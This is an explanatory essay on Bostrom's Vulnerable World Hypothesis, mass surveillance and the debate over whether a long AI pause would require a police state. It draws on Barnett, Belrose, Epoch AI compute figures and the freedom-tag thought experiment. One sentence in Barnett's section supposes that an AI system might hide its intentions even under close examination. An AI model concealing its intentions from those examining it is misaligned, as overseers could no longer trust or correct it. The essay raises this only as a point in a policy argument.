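# Does preventing dangerous technology require mass surveillance?

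## What the argument claims

Some technologies can do great harm and are easy to copy. One argument holds that a society can reliably prevent their misuse only by watching all of its members all of the time. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the best-known version, which is that only mass surveillance offers general protection against such inventions. Opponents of an AI pause have since taken up the argument. A pause would be a legal halt, for a fixed or indefinite time, to training AI systems above a stated level. These opponents say that governments could enforce one for decades only by building a police state.

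In outline, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Some technology, existing or still to come, allows one person or a small group to cause a catastrophe.
2. Almost anyone can reproduce that technology, either from common materials or by copying files.
3. A few people would misuse it, and no threat of punishment would deter them.
4. Prevention must therefore stop nearly every attempt, because a handful of successes, or even one, would be catastrophic.

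Conclusion: since an attempt could come from anyone, governments must watch everyone all the time.

Nuclear weapons satisfy the first premise but not the second. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and Bostrom counts only nine states that have one. The two routes in the second premise also differ. A government that wants to remove a common material can at least search for it and seize it, though the effort may be expensive and work badly. But copying a file leaves the original in place, and nobody can tell from outside how many copies exist.

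The third premise is that a tiny minority of people would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it, whether from hatred, revenge, delusion or a wish to see what would happen. Bostrom calls them the apocalyptic residual. The premise is true even if very few such people exist.

The fourth premise follows from the other three only if each successful attempt does enough damage. States tolerate some failure to prevent ordinary crime. Every state forbids murder, but murders still happen, and the courts deal with the murderers afterwards. When punishment would come too late to matter, states have to rely entirely on preventive policing, which means stopping a forbidden act before it happens. If a thousand people make an attempt and the police stop 99 in every 100, ten succeed. That would be an excellent result if each success burned down a house, but a billion people would die if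 each killed a hundred million.

The argument must also assume that only watching everyone could stop nearly every attempt, or its conclusion does not follow from the premises.

### Other ways to limit a technology

Catching people in the act is one of at least five ways to limit the harm from a dangerous technology, and each fails under some conditions.

| Method | How it limits harm | When it fails |
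|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Those who know how the technology works keep it to themselves | Someone leaks the knowledge, or others rediscover it |
| Control of inputs | Governments restrict the materials, machines or services that the technology needs | The inputs are already everywhere, or too many ordinary trades depend on them |
| Deterrence | The threat of punishment puts people off | The attacker does not care about punishment |
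| Defence | Vaccines, filters or secure software reduce the damage an attempt does | Protection stays much harder to build than the weapon, or arrives after it |
| Interception | Police detect an attempt in preparation and stop it | Preparation is too quick, too well hidden or too much like ordinary activity |

Bostrom considers similar options and finds no general solution in secrecy, input controls, deterrence or defence, though he thinks interception backed by surveillance comes closer to one. He argues that each of the other methods fails against some conceivable technology, and he wants protection against inventions that nobody has yet foreseen. A single method may still be enough against a particular technology. He calls restricting access to materials and equipment a great way to mitigate some threats. This works best where there is a choke point, a scarce input or process that a dangerous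 technology needs and that few suppliers control.

Defence can also be partial. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, treats resilience as a separate layer of protection. Resilience here means a society's ability to resist shocks, keep working through them, recover and adapt. Examples include response plans for AI-assisted cyberattacks, but the experts add that there is little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against harms from AI. If they did work, the fourth premise would be weaker, because a society that can absorb some successful attacks does not have to stop nearly all of them.

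### Necessary, sufficient and worthwhile

If every step of the argument is correct, it shows only that mass surveillance is necessary, meaning that prevention fails without it. It does not show that surveillance is sufficient for prevention to succeed, or that it is worth its downsides, which include the risk that a government uses the system against its own people.

Whether mass surveillance is necessary, whether it is sufficient, and whether it is justified are separate questions. A state may need to watch everyone in its territory, and do so perfectly, but an attack can still come from a neighbouring state that watches nobody. Surveillance can also be sufficient without being necessary. Cameras on every citizen might well stop people from stealing plutonium, but so might guards where it is stored. Someone could also accept that surveillance is both necessary and sufficient and still reject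 it because they consider the catastrophe unlikely and the loss of privacy certain.

Bostrom gives a different answer to each of the three questions. He writes that preventive policing backed by universal real-time surveillance "may thus be necessary" against a technology that lets individuals cause mass destruction. He says surveillance alone is not sufficient, because states may disagree about what to forbid or may themselves be the danger, but he thinks surveillance together with effective global governance would handle most cases. He offers no overall judgment on whether surveillance would be worth it, but he counts the argument as a considerable reason in favour of stronger surveillance and global governance. He takes the weight of that reason to be roughly proportional to the probability that a civilization-wrecking technology of this kind lies ahead.

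Press accounts left out these distinctions when Bostrom presented the paper at a TED conference in April 2019. Futurism, a technology news site, reported him as arguing that mass government surveillance "will be necessary", without the qualifier "may". Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, opened its report, *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, by saying that he had put forward a case for mass government surveillance. The same article later included his correction that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but describes what a general capacity for protection would require.

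The correction means that a person can believe general protection against unknown inventions would take mass surveillance and also believe that controlling one known technology, such as advanced AI, would take much less.

### Mass surveillance and targeted monitoring

Mass surveillance is the continuous monitoring of a whole population, including people not suspected of any wrongdoing. Targeted monitoring covers only particular materials, machines, sites or occupations.

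Nuclear reactor inspections are a clear example of targeted monitoring. A nuclear bomb needs material that few places hold, so inspectors can visit those places. They check the fuel against the operator's records and talk to staff who took the job knowing that inspectors would come. The inspections don't involve people who live nearby.

At the other extreme, Bostrom imagined a device that he named, with some irony, the "freedom tag". Every citizen wears one around the neck. Its cameras and microphones upload continuously, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers review anything suspicious and can send the police. The system monitors everyone, rather than a list of sites or materials, because it is meant for a world in which someone might make a dangerous technology in any kitchen.

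The two differ in whether a person can stay outside the system. Anyone can avoid reactor inspections by not working with uranium, but nobody can opt out of the tag. Intrusiveness does not separate them very well, because inspectors may monitor a reactor operator more closely than street cameras monitor anyone.

The same rule can also move from targeted monitoring toward mass surveillance as a technology spreads. A requirement to register a certain machine is targeted monitoring when a few hundred laboratories own one, but it comes close to mass surveillance once every household does. Bostrom's examples of narrower measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and having a few closely monitored firms make DNA to order, all depend on the relevant equipment staying rare.

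*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge master's dissertation by Kembery (2024), applied this point to AI. Kembery argued that present rules are based on the assumption that dangerous models come from large computing clusters, which are expensive and easy to track. If small, cheap or widely copied models acquired the same abilities, those rules would not cover them. In the worst case, he wrote, regulators would face the "colossal and impossible task" of regulating almost every device with the computing power of a smartphone. Much of the dispute over AI therefore depends on what kind of computer a dangerous system needs.

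### Training, running and copying AI models

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing it line by line. During training, software runs an enormous number of examples through a network of simple processing units and repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units. These strengths, called weights or parameters, are numbers, and the finished model is essentially a very large file of them. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means using this file to answer a question or carry out a task.

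Training and running an AI system both use computing power, or compute, but on very different scales. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the main stage of training a leading model takes weeks or months, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and costs roughly $500 million for the computing alone. Running the model for one user takes a tiny fraction of that compute, although newer models that reason at length before answering use more than earlier ones.

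Training runs are usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations they use. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, puts the largest known run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A gaming card performing 200 trillion operations a second without pause would need about 80,000 years to complete that run. The largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's records has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100s, a common specialized AI chip that performs around a quadrillion operations a second. It would finish the run in a little over a week at full speed, or in several weeks at the lower speeds that real training achieves. The data centre cost about $35 billion and has a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts. Sites of this size are hard to hide, and Epoch AI tracks them through satellite images and building permits, without any powers of inspection.

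This gap between data centres and home computers explains why proposals for a pause usually refer to compute. *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, records some agreement that participating governments would ban models trained with more compute than a set limit, such as the amount used for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Smaller models would stay legal, perhaps under a regulator. Models under a fixed limit would still become more capable through algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let developers reach the same capability with less compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that training becomes two to six times more efficient each year.

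Copying is a separate problem from training. Some developers publish the weights of their models, and anyone with suitable hardware can then copy and run these open-weight models, or retrain them and remove the safeguards against misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that a developer cannot recall the weights after releasing them. The scarcity of training hardware gives no protection for these models, because the developer has already trained them. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average.

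A published model may still be too big for a home computer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take up 1.4 terabytes, more than forty times the memory of a top gaming card. But Epoch AI estimates that a single such card, costing under $2,500, can run smaller models that match the best performance of six to twelve months earlier. It cautions that small models are often tuned to do well on tests and may lag further behind in real use.

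For AI, the second premise of the argument covers two claims. Copying an existing open-weight model is already easy, but it is an open question whether any such model is dangerous enough to satisfy the first premise. Training a new frontier model is still far beyond an individual's means, though it is unclear how long that will last.

Opponents of an AI pause expect dangerous AI to become cheap and easy to make, and conclude that a lasting ban would require a police state and is not worth having. Pause advocates argue that the most dangerous systems depend on scarce chips and a small number of skilled researchers, so governments can monitor those without monitoring everyone else. A third group would rather invest in defence and keep the technology open, so that more attacks fail and no government has to catch every attacker in advance.

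## Bostrom's case that only mass surveillance gives general protection

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back in the urn, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

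Bostrom concedes that the urn is a crude picture. Researchers usually have some idea of what they will find, and one discovery tends to lead to others. But if the urn does contain a black ball and people keep drawing, somebody will eventually pull it out, and he asks what a civilization would need to have in place by then.

### The "easy nukes" thought experiment

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. Physicists later found that a bomb needs material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

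Szilard would first try secrecy. Explaining to his colleagues why they should stop publishing would spread the idea, but few would stop without an explanation. Even if he and Einstein then persuaded President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories, the physicists who lost their jobs would try to guess the secret, and some would guess right. One would boast to a friend, another would publish in protest, and scientists abroad would discover it independently.

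Seizing the ingredients would also fail. A government could ban glass production and confiscate window panes, but broken glass would lie around for decades, and no modern society can do without metal. In the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic, nihilists, extortionists and curious people blow up one city after another, and the authorities respond by executing people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials, paying informants and raiding homes. In his pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody has the means to build another bomb.

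The physicist Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices, so energy is not what makes bombs expensive. He also quotes Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, who believed that a crude weapon would be simple to make for someone who already had the plutonium. If Taylor was right, the world has been protected mostly by the luck that plutonium is scarce, and the next dangerous invention may not need anything so scarce.

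### The hypothesis and the evidence for it

Loosely stated, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. The exact version is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is Bostrom's term for the present world order, which has three features.

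1. States have limited powers of preventive policing. They cannot watch and intervene reliably enough to make a crime virtually impossible, even one that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
2. The world has limited global governance. States have no reliable way to solve problems that require them to cooperate, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have widely differing motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

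Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. In 2019, 15 per cent of the population was nearly 1.2 billion people. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of humanity. The Great Depression, by comparison, cut world GDP by 15 per cent or less. Bostrom sets the threshold well short of extinction because he is asking what would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to surveillance and world government. He presumes that even people who deeply distrust surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

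Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but adds that nobody should be at all confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson, in his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, acknowledges that Bostrom does not claim our world is vulnerable. Hanson objects to the many people in technology who say that guns, germs and hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage. He says he has not yet seen a data series that shows such a trend for any of these harms. He also warns that extreme cases are a bad basis for general rules.

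But a world could be vulnerable without any such trend. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, each grain sealed in a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen a fire that could warn them of the danger. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen out of carbon dioxide, and someone who understood the chemistry could start a fire that spread across the sand and destroyed everything in its path.

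Nielsen's example shows that the hypothesis could be true without anyone suspecting it, but it gives no reason to think that Earth is like his planet. He also describes a rough converse, the "Friendly World Hypothesis" that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and treats the two as ends of a continuum. Since Bostrom makes the strength of his argument depend on the probability of a vulnerable world, the lack of evidence about that probability is a serious limitation.

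### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could devastate civilization, and domestic surveillance is central to only one of them.

| Type | Source of the danger | Bostrom's example | Use of domestic surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes" | Central |
| 2a | A few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do it | "Safe first strike" | Doubtful, and possibly harmful |
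| 2b | Very many people each gain from a slightly damaging act, and the damage adds up | "Worse global warming" | Usually unnecessary |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk that its users misjudge | "Surprising strangelets" | Little, since nobody is breaking a rule |

Whether a technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on both how easy it is to use and how much damage it does. Suppose five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Bostrom doubts that this would qualify, since most cities would probably survive. A germ that kills billions would qualify even if it took the same team a year to make, because one success would be enough. He expects civilization would probably fall within a few years, and he names al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo as groups that sought nuclear and biological weapons and would likely have used them. A bomb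 that destroys only one city can also qualify if it is very easy to make, because hundreds of people acting independently might each destroy a city.

Type 2a is about incentives. From the mid-1960s, each Cold War superpower could still retaliate after a surprise attack, partly because its submarines were hard to find. Bostrom imagines an invention that makes submarines easy to track. The side that struck first might then expect to survive largely unharmed, so each side would have reason to strike before the other did. Only large states have the weapons in this scenario, and their leaders can be ordinary people.

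For Type 2b, Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that the world faces 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three. Governments would not need to catch every polluter in the act, since emissions take time to build up and courts can penalize polluters afterwards. He allows that some Type 2b cases could be exceptions, such as an invention that makes organized crime far easier to expand.

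Type 0 covers bad luck. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. A similar mistake about a physics experiment could in principle destroy the planet, for instance by setting off a reaction that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but their calculations could be wrong, as the ones for Castle Bravo were.

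The case for mass surveillance therefore rests mainly on Type 1. Someone who doubts that individuals will ever gain such destructive power can accept all of Bostrom's arguments about arms races and the climate and still reject mass surveillance.

### The argument by elimination

Under the hypothesis, devastation follows if technology keeps advancing and the semi-anarchic default condition persists. Bostrom considers four ways to prevent it: stopping technological progress, changing people's motives, or building extremely effective preventive policing or effective global governance. He argues that the first two have only limited promise, which leaves policing and governance.

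Bostrom counts ideas and institutions as technologies along with machines, so stopping all technological development would mean ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere. He considers this unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour giving up particular lines of research, such as laser isotope separation, which could make it easier to enrich uranium in a small plant. More broadly, he recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection comes first, or at least soon after. This can buy time, but on its own it fails against a weapon that remains much easier to build than any defence, however far technology advances.

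Changing motives might help a lot with Type 2a, where winning over a few governments could be enough. It does much less for Type 1, since some weapons would need only one willing user in the world. Bostrom suggests that even halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent.

He gives the assumption behind this estimate but not the arithmetic, which is short. Let R be the number of people who would use the weapon, and N the number of successful attackers needed to devastate civilization. Devastation follows if R is at least as large as N. Nobody knows N for a weapon that does not exist yet, so Bostrom spreads the probability evenly over orders of magnitude. N is then as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000, and so on up to some limit of 10ᴷ. For any R within that range,

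P(devastation) = log₁₀ R / K.

Halving R subtracts log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, from log₁₀ R, so the risk falls by the fraction 0.3 / log₁₀ R, whatever K is. The reduction is 10 per cent if a thousand people would use the weapon and 5 per cent if a million would. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. One in a million was about 7,700 people in 2019, and halving that number would reduce the risk by just under 8 per cent.

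The reduction is so small because halving R helps only when N lies between half of R and R. If 300 attackers are enough, it makes no difference whether 8,000 people are willing or 4,000. This result depends on knowing almost nothing about N. If a particular weapon were known to need about as many attackers as actually exist, the same halving could prevent the catastrophe. The arithmetic also applies to police who stop half of all attempts, which is one reason Bostrom wants prevention to be extremely reliable.

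He thinks screening is more useful in the first years after a discovery, while the technique still requires a specialist laboratory. Vetting job applicants at these laboratories could noticeably reduce the risk and give governments time to prepare more durable protection.

He then argues that narrower countermeasures would not give general protection. Secrecy fails as soon as one person decides to publish. In the 1970s, the American magazine *The Progressive* decided to publish secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the government. Input controls would not help if a weapon could be made from glass and metal, and deterrence would not stop the apocalyptic residual. One laboratory's caution does almost nothing to stop attackers outside it.

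Governments normally combine several of these methods, however, and an attacker would have to get past all of them. Bostrom accepts that such combinations are worth having, but objects that they protect against "only special subsets of scenarios" and may not last.

A technology is a Type-1 vulnerability only if it makes devastation extremely likely. A man-made plague therefore doesn't qualify if good vaccines and masks would stop it and countries would have them in time. This protects Bostrom from the objection that such defences would work without any surveillance, but it also means that nobody can apply his conclusion to a real technology without first showing that the usual defences would fail. Nielsen makes a related point about dangerous recipes in general. For example, whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends on people's immunity as well as on the germ.

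### The High-tech Panopticon

If a Type-1 vulnerability exists, the police have to notice an attack while someone is still preparing it, and they cannot know beforehand who will attempt one. Bostrom concludes that states would need to monitor their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who begins preparing an attack. How well this works would depend on how long the preparation takes, how visible it is, and whether it looks different from innocent activity. He thinks a state making full use of today's technology could already deal with a considerable part of the range of Type-1 scenarios.

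To show what intensive surveillance might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" built around the freedom tag. The name recalls Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a guard could watch any inmate at any time. The "freedom officers" in "patriot monitoring stations" review suspicious video and can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover the space, as they do in most indoor environments. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how else a government might use such a system.

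Bostrom writes that if the yearly cost fell to around $140 a person, monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For 2019, this is true only if GDP is measured at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. Monitoring that year's 7.7 billion people would have cost almost $1.1 trillion, which is about 0.8 per cent of world GDP at purchasing power parity (roughly $135 trillion) but about 1.2 per cent at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion). Market rates are the better guide for chips and cameras, which countries buy at world prices, while purchasing power parity is better for local wages.

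The difference matters little. The $140 is the weaker number, because Bostrom offers it as an example, not an estimate. It comes to 38 cents a day for the device, a constant upload of video, the computing to analyse it, and the officers. He says the system might even save money by nearly eliminating many forms of crime, but he gives no figures for those savings, and they depend on the system working as intended.

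Two of Bostrom's notes describe milder versions. Only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" might have to wear tags, or the authorities might bar people under weaker suspicion from buying the necessary equipment. These measures would leave most of the population alone, but they would work only if the police could tell roughly who is dangerous. After a few great cities had been destroyed, Bostrom thinks, there would likely be strong support for going much further and locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

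Domestic surveillance would also not be enough if one careless country could release a lethal germ on the rest of the world. In that case, Bostrom argues, a state that refused to control its citizens because it valued their freedom or privacy too highly would be like a failed state that shelters pirates. He wants global governance strong enough to deal with such refusals. In theory, he notes, a single dominant superpower would be enough if it could impose the system on everyone in an emergency.

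### Building the system before anyone needs it

Bostrom doubts that a government that rejected mass surveillance today would have time to build the system if a black ball came into view. He imagines that a top biology laboratory published an article last week, and that a blogger seeking page views is now explaining how anyone could use the result for mass destruction. The authorities might have days or even hours to act, while a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, on top of the time needed to win political support.

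International agreement could be slower still. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real danger, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom estimates that the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms.

He therefore considers building the capacity for intrusive surveillance in advance and leaving most of it unused. This makes the most sense for a discovery that becomes dangerous overnight and requires nothing rare. It is much less persuasive for a technology that takes years of visible work in expensive facilities, because governments can see it coming and put controls on those facilities first. The first real atomic bomb, for example, exploded twelve years after Szilard's walk and required large industrial plants.

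Bostrom himself raises the main objection, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism." The objection is that building such a system is risky even if its builders never intend to use it for totalitarian rule. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that the police could switch on only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to get rid of and would give enormous power to any later government that panicked or acted in bad faith.

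In reply, Bostrom suggests that structured transparency, in which several independent parties must consent before the system can operate, could make abuse harder. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a crisis. He thinks that even if the danger of totalitarianism still rose overall, it might be worth accepting for protection against Type-1 threats.

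Bostrom offers these replies as possibilities, without attaching probabilities to them. Soon after Britain's AI summit in November 2023, he told Florence Read of the online magazine UnHerd that a global surveillance dystopia that nobody could ever overthrow might itself count as an existential catastrophe. He added that AI could let a government work out what each citizen thinks of it, and that a sufficiently powerful regime might use this to make itself impossible to overthrow. A full comparison would have to weigh that risk against the risk of a black ball. The 2019 paper does not attempt one, and Bostrom says he leaves the downsides almost entirely aside because they are already well known.

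### What Bostrom advocates

Bostrom describes his argument as a pro tanto reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, meaning that it counts in favour of doing so without settling the matter. It supports only the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, and to solve international problems where failure would mean devastation.

In practice, Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures, mostly in biology, none of which requires watching the whole population. Besides background checks, governments could track key materials and equipment, require suppliers to know their customers, and improve systems for whistleblowers. Funding bodies could ask whether a line of research would make things easier for terrorists. He also recommends better disease monitoring and air filtration.

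Many people heard a shorter version of the argument in *How civilization could destroy itself* (2019), Bostrom's conversation with the head of TED, Chris Anderson, which has had about 2.6 million views. Some press accounts were more careful than others. Business Insider (2019) hedged the claim in its headline, writing that in Bostrom's view mass surveillance "might be the only way to save humanity". Cherwell printed both Bostrom's correction that the paper does not exactly argue for mass surveillance and his admission that surveillance and global governance carry "huge downsides and indeed massive risks".

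Émile Torres attacked turnkey totalitarianism as part of a wider case against longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. *Response to Torres The Case Against Longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that longtermists are not committed to it. On Bostrom's account, a small chance of a vulnerable world gives only a correspondingly weak reason for constant surveillance of everyone. Other critics have misread him as holding that even a small chance requires it.

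Still, the critics have a point about presentation. Bostrom's article appeared in a policy journal and opens with a box of policy implications, one of which is that a general capacity to deal with easy mass destruction "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". He explains at length in the paper that he offers no overall judgment on surveillance, but he does not mention this in the box. Near the end, he also tells readers with influence over policing or global governance that fundamental changes in those areas may be the only way to achieve general protection. A policymaker could reasonably take that as encouragement. On a fair reading, Bostrom argues for giving surveillance more weight than it would otherwise have, but does not recommend building a worldwide surveillance system.

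### Where the race to superintelligence fits

Bostrom says little about AI in the paper, but a note on Type 2a discusses the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The note follows a hypothetical version of a real episode. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom supposes that the calculations had instead left a 1 per cent chance that it would, and that ruling this out would have taken another ten years. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would have wanted to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler would not, and might have gone ahead for that reason.

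He thinks AI developers could be in the same position. The leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival that will take greater risks. This race could lead to a catastrophe even if nobody in it wants one, and the developers may be few and well known.

Bostrom doubts that domestic surveillance does much for Type 2a. It might make treaties easier to verify, but he finds it equally plausible that more surveillance would make matters worse, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments with strong control over their own people, able to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. He prescribes global coordination instead. For the first-strike scenario, he proposes that states give up their nuclear weapons and accept inspections, a form of targeted monitoring, that are as intrusive as necessary to make sure nobody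 rebuilds them.

Opponents of an AI pause who cite the paper as evidence that a ban needs a police state therefore have to show that dangerous AI will become cheap enough for individuals or small groups to build, which would move it from Type 2a to Type 1. Bostrom's note does not include that premise.

Bostrom does not support a permanent ban. He told Read that one "could be very bad", and that he would like advanced AI to arrive before a revolution in biotechnology, because AI that went well could help with the dangers that followed. He also said in the interview that the world should worry somewhat more about AI than it did.

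## The case that a long AI pause ends in a police state

Opponents of a pause need to show that dangerous AI will become cheap, which Bostrom's paper does not do. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argues that advanced AI will eventually cost so little to train that governments would need a global police state to hold it back for more than a few decades. The essay was part of the 2023 debate recounted in *Pause For Thought*.

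Barnett argues against a long pause. He says he is quite uncertain about the costs and benefits of a brief one, and he thinks many other kinds of AI regulation may be desirable.

### Why a short pause might become a long one

Barnett gave a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would restrict advanced AI by law for over a decade, with no fixed end date. He sees three ways this could happen. Governments could pass an open-ended ban, as many have done for human cloning. They could also extend a pause meant to be temporary. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which then became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. Or regulators could make the rules so strict that they amount to a ban. Building a nuclear plant is legal in the United States, but the country's nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

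Barnett expects governments to extend an AI pause by default, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. A system might hide its intentions even under close examination. He doubts that developers could prove safety within decades if the law required it.

A pause could also become riskier to lift the longer it lasted. Chips would keep improving while developers were not allowed to use them for large training runs, creating a stock of unused computing power called a compute overhang. Once the pause ended, developers could use all of that computing power at once, and AI capabilities might improve very quickly. Governments that foresaw this might prefer to extend the pause.

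Some moratoriums end quickly. Barnett mentions the 1974 halt to research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. His examples of lasting bans include those on human cloning and above-ground nuclear tests. Governments have kept both bans for decades without a police state. This seems to count against Barnett, though his argument relies heavily on the wealth that AI could bring, and a country would not become rich by breaking either ban.

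### From cheap computing to a police state

Barnett first uses the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's median estimate of the human brain's computing power to conclude that it should eventually be possible to train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP. He does not show the arithmetic, but multiplying Carlsmith's central figure of about 10¹⁵ operations a second by the roughly one billion (10⁹) seconds that a 30-year-old has lived gives 10²⁴. In 2023 that much computing cost around $1 million. A thousand H100 chips running at full speed could do it in under 12 days.

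The largest known training run used 500 times as much compute as Barnett's figure, so developers are nowhere near the efficiency he has in mind, and the brain's example doesn't show when they will reach it. His figure is also for human-level AI, while the proposals of 2026 mostly aim to prevent superintelligence, which might need much more compute.

Second, he argues that a trained system is easy to copy and might run on consumer devices. The human brain weighs 1.4 kilograms and uses 12 watts, so human-level intelligence does not in principle require a data centre.

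The third step is about hardware. Barnett writes that the price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban raised the cost of making chips by 1,000 per cent, or elevenfold, about three and a half halvings would cancel the increase. That would take seven years at the faster rate and a little over ten at the slower one. Barnett says it may take only a decade.

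This calculation assumes that the ban raises chip prices once without slowing later progress. A ban that harsh would probably also shrink the market that pays for better chips, and prices might then fall much more slowly. Barnett's assumption fits better with a pause that restricts only training, because chipmakers could keep developing faster chips for games, science and other legal uses.

Fourth, better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability. Barnett cites an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that in computer vision this requirement halved roughly every nine months, though with wide uncertainty. That is about a 2.5-fold improvement each year, near the low end of the range that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites for AI training. Chip factories are large and few, but Barnett thinks algorithmic progress comes mostly from small-scale work, such as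 experiments in AI labs and ideas that researchers post online. He argues that governments could halt it only with an unprecedented global monitoring apparatus and a police force that suppresses "what is ordinarily considered free speech".

He treats two kinds of control as one, but a government could use them separately. Officials can censor published research without watching everyone, because they can read what researchers publish. They can also restrict what the staff of known laboratories work on. Mass surveillance is necessary only if officials must also stop people from developing and sharing ideas in private, and if a few such exchanges would defeat the pause.

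Barnett's last step deals with countries that refuse to take part. He compares them to tax havens, which persist despite repeated international efforts to end them because they profit from low taxes. A country that broke an AI pause might gain far more, perhaps becoming richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined. He concludes that a long pause would probably need a world government, and that creating one might mean war with countries that did not want to join.

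These steps lead him to think that a global police state is plausibly the only way to sustain a pause for more than a few decades. He quotes Bostrom's description of the freedom tag to illustrate how such a regime might work. He admits that he is unsure of this conclusion, because it is hard to know how well countries and people could cooperate.

### Barnett's view of the trade-off

Barnett does not accuse pause advocates of wanting a police state, and he says he is "not dogmatically opposed" to one. If an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, he would agree that it was worse than a police state. But he thinks proposing a global police state requires strong evidence, and in 2023 he did not think the arguments for an AI catastrophe were strong enough. He found them abstract and poorly connected to how real AI systems behaved. GPT-4, for example, seemed to him to understand most of the nuances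 of human morality.

That judgement is now three years old. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (September 2026) reported that big technology companies were releasing increasingly powerful models which they admitted they might not be able to control. Such evidence helps in judging whether a pause would be worth its drawbacks, but it doesn't affect Barnett's claim about what a long pause would require.

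Those harms might outlast the pause. Barnett points out that East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification, and he worries that a totalitarian culture could persist after an AI ban ends. A long pause would also delay the wealth and medical advances that AI might bring. The main benefit, extra time for safety research, would probably shrink with each year.

### A leaky pause or an intrusive one

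Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who took part in the same debate, argued that governments are unlikely ever to establish a global pause that does what its advocates want. Belrose added that if they did, the institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent global tyranny unacceptably likely, and referred readers to Barnett on this point.

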